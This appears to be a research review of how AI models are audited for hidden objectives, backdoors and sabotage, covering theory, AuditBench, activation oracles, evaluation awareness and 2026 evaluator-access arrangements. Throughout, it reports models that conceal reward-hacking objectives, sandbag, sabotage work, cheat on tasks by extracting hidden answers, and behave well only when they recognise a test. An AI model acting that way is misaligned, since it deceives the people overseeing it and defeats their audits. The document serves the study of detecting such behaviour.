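The programme relies on ARC's no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a simple probabilistic argument makes some behaviour look extremely unlikely and it happens anyway, there must be a structural reason. In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

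The circuit C reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 100, there are 2^200 inputs that end in 100 zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in 100 zeros with probability 2^(−100), so about 2^100 inputs should violate P. The chance that no input violates P is roughly e^(−2^100), so a circuit that has this property needs an explanation.

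The conjecture says that there is an efficient verifier V, which reads a circuit and some advice, such that:

1. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For at least 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice does not have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. If every circuit with the property had a short proof of it, the conjecture would follow immediately, but most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

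Obfuscating a circuit does not obviously produce a counterexample to the conjecture, because the advice could contain the original circuit, an explanation of it and the random key used to obfuscate it. V could then repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches. Someone who had only the obfuscated circuit might still be unable to find this advice, so even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't give an auditor a way to find explanations.

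Much of the support for the general principle comes from mathematics, where many unproved patterns have a simple informal explanation. The Hadamard conjecture is a possible exception. It is the claim that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians widely expect it to be true, but nobody knows a simple argument for why it should be.

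### Deciding what to explain

Even if explanations always exist, an explainer with limited computation needs advice about what to look for. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Nothing in the network explains this, so the explainer has to accept it as a fact about the data. But if the explainer may accept any claim this way, it could also accept that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and the advice would be useless for detecting deception.

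One possible rule is to accept only simple facts. The link between two names takes few bits to describe, whereas a model's good behaviour across all requests may be about as complicated as the model itself. The rule needs a measure of simplicity that works for real networks, and none exists yet.

The explainer could also waste its limited computation on explanations that the model does not contain. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An explainer rewarded for finding deep explanations might try to derive the theory of gravity and run out of time before it reached the part of the model that plans a deception. The explainer could avoid this by recording only the structure that training adds, but it would need to be able to recognise structure. ARC says it has no complete list of the kinds of structure, no good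 way to encode them and no non-trivial case that it fully understands.

### Loss curves

Summaries of training that exist today are much less ambitious. Each helps to predict one kind of property.

| Summary | Contents | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Prediction error throughout training | How much structure the model learned |
| Local learning coefficient | One number for each saved set of weights | When the model's internal structure changes |
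| Hidden Markov model of training | Simple statistics of the weights over many runs | How quickly a run will converge |
| Influence function | Gradients and an approximation of the loss surface | The effect of removing a training example |
| Fine-tuning difference | Weights or activations before and after | What the fine-tuning was about |

Finzi and colleagues use loss curves to estimate a quantity they call epiplexity. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to a data set X, and can also sample from those probabilities, within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

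|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training put into the weights. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss averages 6, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3.1 bits per token over five successive stretches of a billion tokens each, and the final loss is 3. The area is then 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss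 falls almost at once.

This estimate requires only a curve that developers usually record. But it is not a true upper bound on the length of a program for the model, and does not guarantee that a program of that length would run in the allowed time.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, construct an actual code for a trained model, using a teacher model and a student model:

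1. The teacher trains on real data.
2. The student generates numbered batches of text from its own distribution, with a known random seed.
3. A selection rule picks one of these batches in such a way that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution.
4. The code records the number of the chosen batch, and the student trains on that batch.

Repeating the last three steps produces a list of numbers. Anyone with the list, the seed and the student's starting weights can repeat the student's training and obtain the same model, without the teacher or the real data. If the teacher's distribution is Q and the student's is P, each step costs about

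KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/P(x)]

bits, plus a small overhead. For example, if the teacher predicts heads with probability 3/4 and the student with probability 1/2, the cost is 0.19 bits per toss. Recording a particular toss from the teacher's distribution would take 0.81 bits. When the two models agree, the cost is close to zero, however random the text is.

For language models whose size and amount of data are well matched to the computing budget, the code takes about 1 bit per weight, compared with up to 4 for the best methods that round the weights directly. Decoding it requires repeating the student's whole training run. Producing it can be even harder, because one selection method needs on the order of 2^KL candidate batches at each step. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the code's length without producing the code. This calculation takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary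 training.

The length of the code helps predict how well a model will do on new data from the same source. The reasoning resembles that of the earlier PAC bound, where shortening the description of a billion-weight classifier from 8 bits per weight to 1 cuts the number of examples required from about 550 billion to about 69 billion. Qiu and colleagues report the best guarantees so far on how language models with billions of weights will do on new data, and these guarantees improve as the models grow. The code also predicts gradual overfitting when a model goes through the same data many times.

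These guarantees apply to the student, which only approximates the teacher. If the teacher has a backdoor that appears in one in a trillion of its texts, it adds almost nothing to the average loss, and the student will probably never train on an example. An auditor who studied the student would then miss the backdoor.

Epiplexity is also somewhat related to how well a model does on new kinds of task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either with the moves first and the final board position last, or with the position first, so that the model had to work out what moves might have led to it. The second order gave a higher final loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, both models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the second was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

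Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its content, so a high value does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. For the same reason, it detects backdoors poorly. Learning a 100-bit password might add about 100 bits to a total of several billion. Epiplexity can also miss encrypted material. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time, even though a short program produced it.

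### Weights, repeated runs and single examples

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can change without making the model much worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the current value. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For a model with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight is free and the region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

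In an idealised form of Bayesian learning, a lower coefficient means a simpler model that is likely to do better on new data, but gradient descent does not follow that theory exactly. For large networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights around the current ones, and the result depends on the sampler's settings. A sudden change in the coefficient during training can show that the network has reorganised, but not what it has learned.

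Hu and colleagues, in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), trained networks repeatedly with different random seeds and recorded statistics throughout each run, such as the size and variance of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, with hidden states that represent stages of training. Some runs passed through "detour" states that others avoided, and those runs tended to converge more slowly. Learning the states requires many runs of the same kind, so the method suits small networks. It predicts the speed of training but does not identify particular behaviours of the finished model.

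An influence function estimates how the model would differ if one training example had been absent. If n is the number of training examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, removing example z changes the loss on a test case z′ by about

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The idea is easiest to check on a model with one weight, set to the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 15, the method predicts that removing that number lowers the average by 0.1. The true change is 0.101.

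The prediction is this good because the loss has a single lowest point and a simple shape. A large network's loss has neither, and its training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the estimate can differ considerably from the result of retraining. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Influence functions can rank the documents that probably contributed to an answer, but computing them requires the weights and a list of candidate documents.

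An auditor can study fine-tuning by comparing the model before and after it. Subtracting the two sets of weights shows where the changes are largest. Subtracting the two models' activations on the same text can give more information about the topic of the fine-tuning data. If a developer fine-tuned a model only on documents about one fictional company, the average difference in activations may be enough to identify that company, even when the text is unrelated to it. Mixing in other training data can weaken this signal. A backdoor may leave little trace in the activations until its trigger appears in the text. Both comparisons require a trustworthy copy of the earlier model.

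### Testing whether training is stable

Conclusions from one training run carry over to another only if small changes to the data rarely change the result. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, ask whether an auditor can establish this by retraining. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable for data sets of size n if

Pr[|f_n(X) − f_(n−1)(X)| > ε] ≤ δ,

where f_n is the model trained on n random examples, f_(n−1) is the model trained without the last one, and X is a new input. With δ = 0.05, removing one example may change the prediction by more than ε at most 5 percent of the time.

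The auditor can run the training algorithm on any data and with any random seed, and can study the resulting models in full, but cannot read the algorithm's code. The total number of examples across all the training runs must stay within a budget B. The test must also be reliable for every algorithm and every source of data, so it may certify an unstable algorithm with a probability of at most α. Luo and Barber prove that the probability of certifying a stable algorithm is then at most

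α × [(1 − δ*)/(1 − δ)]^(B/n),

where δ* is the true rate of large changes.

The easiest case is an algorithm whose predictions never change by more than ε, so that δ* is 0. If α and δ are both 5 percent, an auditor with a budget for 10 full training runs has at most an 8.4 percent chance of certifying the algorithm, hardly better than the 5 percent chance from a random guess. With 30 runs the limit is 23 percent, and reaching 80 percent takes at least 54 runs. If δ* is 4 percent instead of 0, reaching 80 percent takes about 265 runs. This many runs is manageable for a small model but not for a language model that takes weeks to train.

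The limit exists because an algorithm can behave well in every run the auditor tries and badly in others. For instance, it might become unstable only for a small range of random seeds. Unless the auditor uses one of those seeds, the results are the same as for a stable algorithm.

A shortage of data also limits the auditor, and more computation does not always remove this limit. Suppose the auditor has only enough labelled examples for one data set of size n, and the labels can be any real number. The chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm is then at most 5.3 percent, however many times the auditor retrains it. If only a few labels and inputs are possible, the auditor may be able to make up for the missing data by trying them all.

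Luo and Barber show that a simple test nearly reaches the computational limit when data are plentiful. The auditor splits the data into separate sets, trains on each with and without its last example, and counts how often the predictions differ by more than ε. Each comparison takes two training runs, but the paper's budget for this test counts only one, so the test needs about twice as much computation as the budget allows.

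The theorem does not apply to an auditor who can read the training code. Proofs from the definitions alone show that some simple methods are stable, including ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Luo and Barber suggest studying cases where the auditor knows how part of an algorithm works, such as when a complicated network computes the features and a simple regression makes the final prediction.

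## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

The known limits on reading weights come from constructed or very small networks, so they don't show how well auditors do on a working language model. Researchers test this by training a model to have a property they know, then giving it to an auditor who doesn't know the property. They can then score the auditor's answer and compare auditors with different tools.

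### Teams with and without the weights

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had trained a model to exploit faults in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three teams could study the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an interface. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not.

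This result favours deeper access, but only weakly. Only one team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which of them mattered, or whether that team would have failed anyway. No one can rerun the game with the same people once they know the answer. In a similar game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperform on purpose.

Later studies mostly replace the human teams with language models, which can repeat an audit hundreds of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that the researchers had implanted in test models.

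### Secrets that a model uses but denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to act on a fact and deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man). The third obeys an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and never reveals what the instruction says. On tasks that required the secret, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models with the secret in their prompt, so the fine-tuned models had learned it.

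The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. Depending on the trial, it received the audited model's answer to either an ordinary request or a direct demand for the secret, which the audited model often answered with only a refusal.

Two black-box tools worked best on the direct demands. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In persona sampling, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. With either tool, the auditor found the gender or the encoded instruction more than 90 percent of the time, while guessing would get the gender right half the time.

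The white-box tools helped less. The logit lens applies the model's last layer to activations from a middle layer and lists the top-ranked tokens. The sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the gap to refusals, which a model can produce without using its secret, so the activations often contain no trace of it. On ordinary requests, the model does use the secret, and the white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools gave no such help on the original, untrained models, so the signal came from the secret and not from the prompts. The exception was a slight signal for the Base64 instruction, which the original model could partly decode.

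In the word game, nearly every method failed when the auditor asked for the word directly, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Prefilling did notably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

The choice of training data changed Cywiński and colleagues' comparison of black-box and white-box access. In an earlier draft, they trained the word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. The models' activations were then always biased towards the secret, so white-box tools looked unrealistically good in the word game. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat corrected this.

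The test also handicaps the auditor in ways a real audit would not. Anyone with a decoder can read Base64, so the researchers chose an auditor that could not decode it. They concede that a person or a capable model might extract the secrets in a few turns of ordinary conversation.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others uncritically praise users who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained one pair of models on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and another pair on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. One model in each pair was then trained to answer without confessing to the behaviour, and the other went through a stronger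 procedure that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. Each set of tools got 896 runs, 16 on each model. The agent could always chat with the model, so chat alone is the baseline.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
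|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or completion of raw text | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Persona sampling with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

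The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the answers at once. It made a large difference because the agent used the tools badly without it. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts, and they lowered the rate by three to four points on models with the stronger training. Black-box tools also performed poorly on the hardest group, the transcript models with the stronger training, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

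A tool can lower the agent's success rate by giving it false leads. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, which the agent spent its time investigating. The agent also missed correct leads. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

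The white-box tools may also have used the wrong activations. Three of the five, including the sparse autoencoder, used activations from 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only when someone asks about a specific bill, generic prompts may not activate whatever produces it. Cywiński and colleagues found the same problem with refusals. Black-box tools also need the right prompt, but a helper model can easily try hundreds.

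White-box tools sometimes helped. Auditors using plain chat identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but prefilling and text completion with a helper each reached 15. The model was one of 12 on which the team had developed its tools, so even the 8 may overstate how much the autoencoder helps. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on models with the stronger training.

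AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent isn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. An auditor working on a real model also has to decide whether there is any hidden behaviour to find.

### Models that answer questions about activations

The outputs of a sparse autoencoder or a logit lens are long and noisy. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An oracle's training includes answering questions with known answers and predicting the text around a given activation. In their main illustration, the model under examination plays a word game in which it must get the user to guess "tree" without saying it, and the oracle's answers identify both the aim of the game and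 the word.

In AuditBench, the oracle was one of the two best white-box tools. It beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours and found the hostility to regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with evaluating these tools, which it calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. In the word game, for example, an oracle that recovered hints about leaves and branches could guess "tree" without detecting any hidden word. The auditor could have made the same guess from the transcript. A fair test therefore needs a control in which another language model answers the same questions from the transcript. Only the oracle's advantage over that model counts as a gain from white-box access.

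The same paper identifies faults in the conversations used to train earlier oracles and in the text-prediction task. Using better conversations and feeding in activations from several layers and positions improved the results, but the paper predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task, which nobody has found yet.

### Implanted and natural behaviour

These results may not carry over to properties that nobody implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually over long training. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise without being implanted to be spread more widely through the network, which would make white-box methods less effective.

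Implanting a behaviour can also make black-box tools look more effective than they are. Text completion with a helper found 87 percent of the behaviours in document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. Those models had been trained on thousands of documents describing their own behaviour, and text completion prompts them to write another. Persona sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in a similar way, by generating users who claimed to work there, as the users in the training data had. A behaviour that arose from ordinary reinforcement learning would not come with such documents.

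Some evidence comes from natural behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found this without needing the weights, using access to the model and its written reasoning through an interface. But cheating of this kind leaves traces in what the model submits, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was hiding a longer-term aim.

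In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five models, including benign ones, which AuditBench lacks. Three versions of an internal Claude model had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two had not. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He was right about all five. He was more than 97 percent confident that each saboteur was one, and less than 50 percent confident that each benign model was.

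Petri alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but the overall report left it out for the other two, and those two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. The evidence was in the black-box transcripts, but a person had to read the worst of them to notice it.

The experiment also shows that knowing where a model will be used helps an auditor. The saboteurs were trained on real tasks from inside Anthropic and behaved almost normally on most others. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that without data from the relevant setting, auditors would struggle to tell them from benign models. An outside auditor who has full access to a model's weights but doesn't know Anthropic's internal work might do worse than an insider who can only chat with the model. However, none of the saboteurs had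 learned to hide, so catching them is a minimum standard for an audit.

### Evaluation awareness

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, can behave well in tests and differently in use. Drawing more samples doesn't correct the resulting bias. Suppose a model sabotages 1 in 100 tasks unless it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 percent of tests. Its measured sabotage rate would be 1 in 2,000. Auditors would expect to find about one case in 2,100 transcripts, compared with 21 if the model recognised no tests.

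The simplest measure is the share of test transcripts in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. One of the saboteurs, given an unauthorised order to release a model, wrote that the request might be a trap and that refusing would build trust for later sabotage. This measure requires the raw reasoning, which many interfaces hide, and it misses a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. It can also count harmless remarks, such as a comment that a programming exercise looks artificial.

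An auditor can instead show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and ask which are which. This measures how well the model can tell them apart when prompted. The resulting rate can be very different from the rate at which the same model does so unprompted, and both depend on how realistic the tests are. Rates in different developers' reports are therefore comparable only if the developers used the same prompts and the same way of counting.

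Neither measure shows whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does. An auditor with white-box access can test this more directly: look for activations that distinguish tests from real use, suppress the difference and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, trained a model to be aware of evaluations and steered it to act as if it were in use. The experiment works only if the model's representation of this awareness can be separated from others, and suppressing an activation may also affect other behaviour.

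Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, refers in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) to joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of evaluation and oversight did affect how models behaved. Treutlein and colleagues have not tested their audit on saboteurs that can recognise synthetic transcripts, though they call this a necessary next step. Until someone does, an audit that finds nothing wrong is much stronger evidence about models that behave the same way everywhere than about models that change their behaviour when watched.

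### The argument for more access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model must guess which inputs matter, and so tend to miss backdoors and other rare failures. These auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for instance, an auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters if the developer later sells the model without the filter.

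With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures, study the mechanism behind a failure, or fine-tune the model to check for dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues add that a model that withstands white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only queries. They also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, so that they can trace a fault to the development decision that caused it.

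Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

AuditBench's best tools were black-box, but this is weak evidence for Google's view that black-box access is enough. The benchmark's white-box tools read or steer activations. It left out gradient-based search and fine-tuning, which the argument by Casper and colleagues relies on heavily. Its best tools also need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor has to be able to write part of the model's reply or control the turn markers, and a developer can withhold both. Proofs about rare triggers already show that in some cases no realistic number of queries is enough. AuditBench is good evidence that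 weights don't help an auditor who lacks the tools or the skill to use them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a more moderate reply, accepting that queries are only a minimum and examining in which settings auditors need more. Queries expose fewer of the developer's secrets than weights do, and the same procedure works on models of any design. The paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a developer can switch models and a model may detect the audit.

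Security is the most serious objection to sharing weights, since developers can't recall a leaked copy. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but can't copy the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. These arrangements protect against copying better than they protect trade secrets, because an auditor who studies a model in detail will learn how it works even without a copy.

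Cost is a smaller obstacle for a large developer than for an outside auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering before their agent could use the output of the autoencoder or the oracle. Black-box tools also needed work, but the helper models that made them effective can query any model.

### What outside evaluators can see in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators of the leading models worked mostly through interfaces. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a version it describes as "railfree", along with the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

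Anthropic had already given METR some information from outside the model. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In early 2026 METR also reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Reviews like these can find faults that querying the model wouldn't reveal. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of another Anthropic risk report that deals with AI research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

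In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in its own company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies have since begun embedding evaluators, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team has started to receive such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

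METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. The architecture matters most for the methods in this field, because estimating behaviour from weights, or searching them for a circuit, requires knowing how the weights fit together. METR may therefore have to rely on Anthropic's staff to run such an analysis. Employee-like access is much broader than white-box access in some respects, but narrower in that it excludes the architecture.

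Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for an evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

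OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations, each with a defined task:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would detect it (six people, four months) |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
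| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the evaluators may receive model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. As written, these terms give deeper access to the model than Anthropic's do. Apollo's agreement also lets it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge what a finding of "no subversion" covers.

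Access to people is more restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

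Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, and doesn't mention the earlier promise. On the terms reported so far, he is right that the programme falls short, because employees can talk to their colleagues without asking for permission.

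Under all these arrangements, the developer picks the evaluator and can end the access. European law allows evaluations that don't depend on the developer's consent. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate such a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. In the United States, Illinois will legally require audits from 2028.
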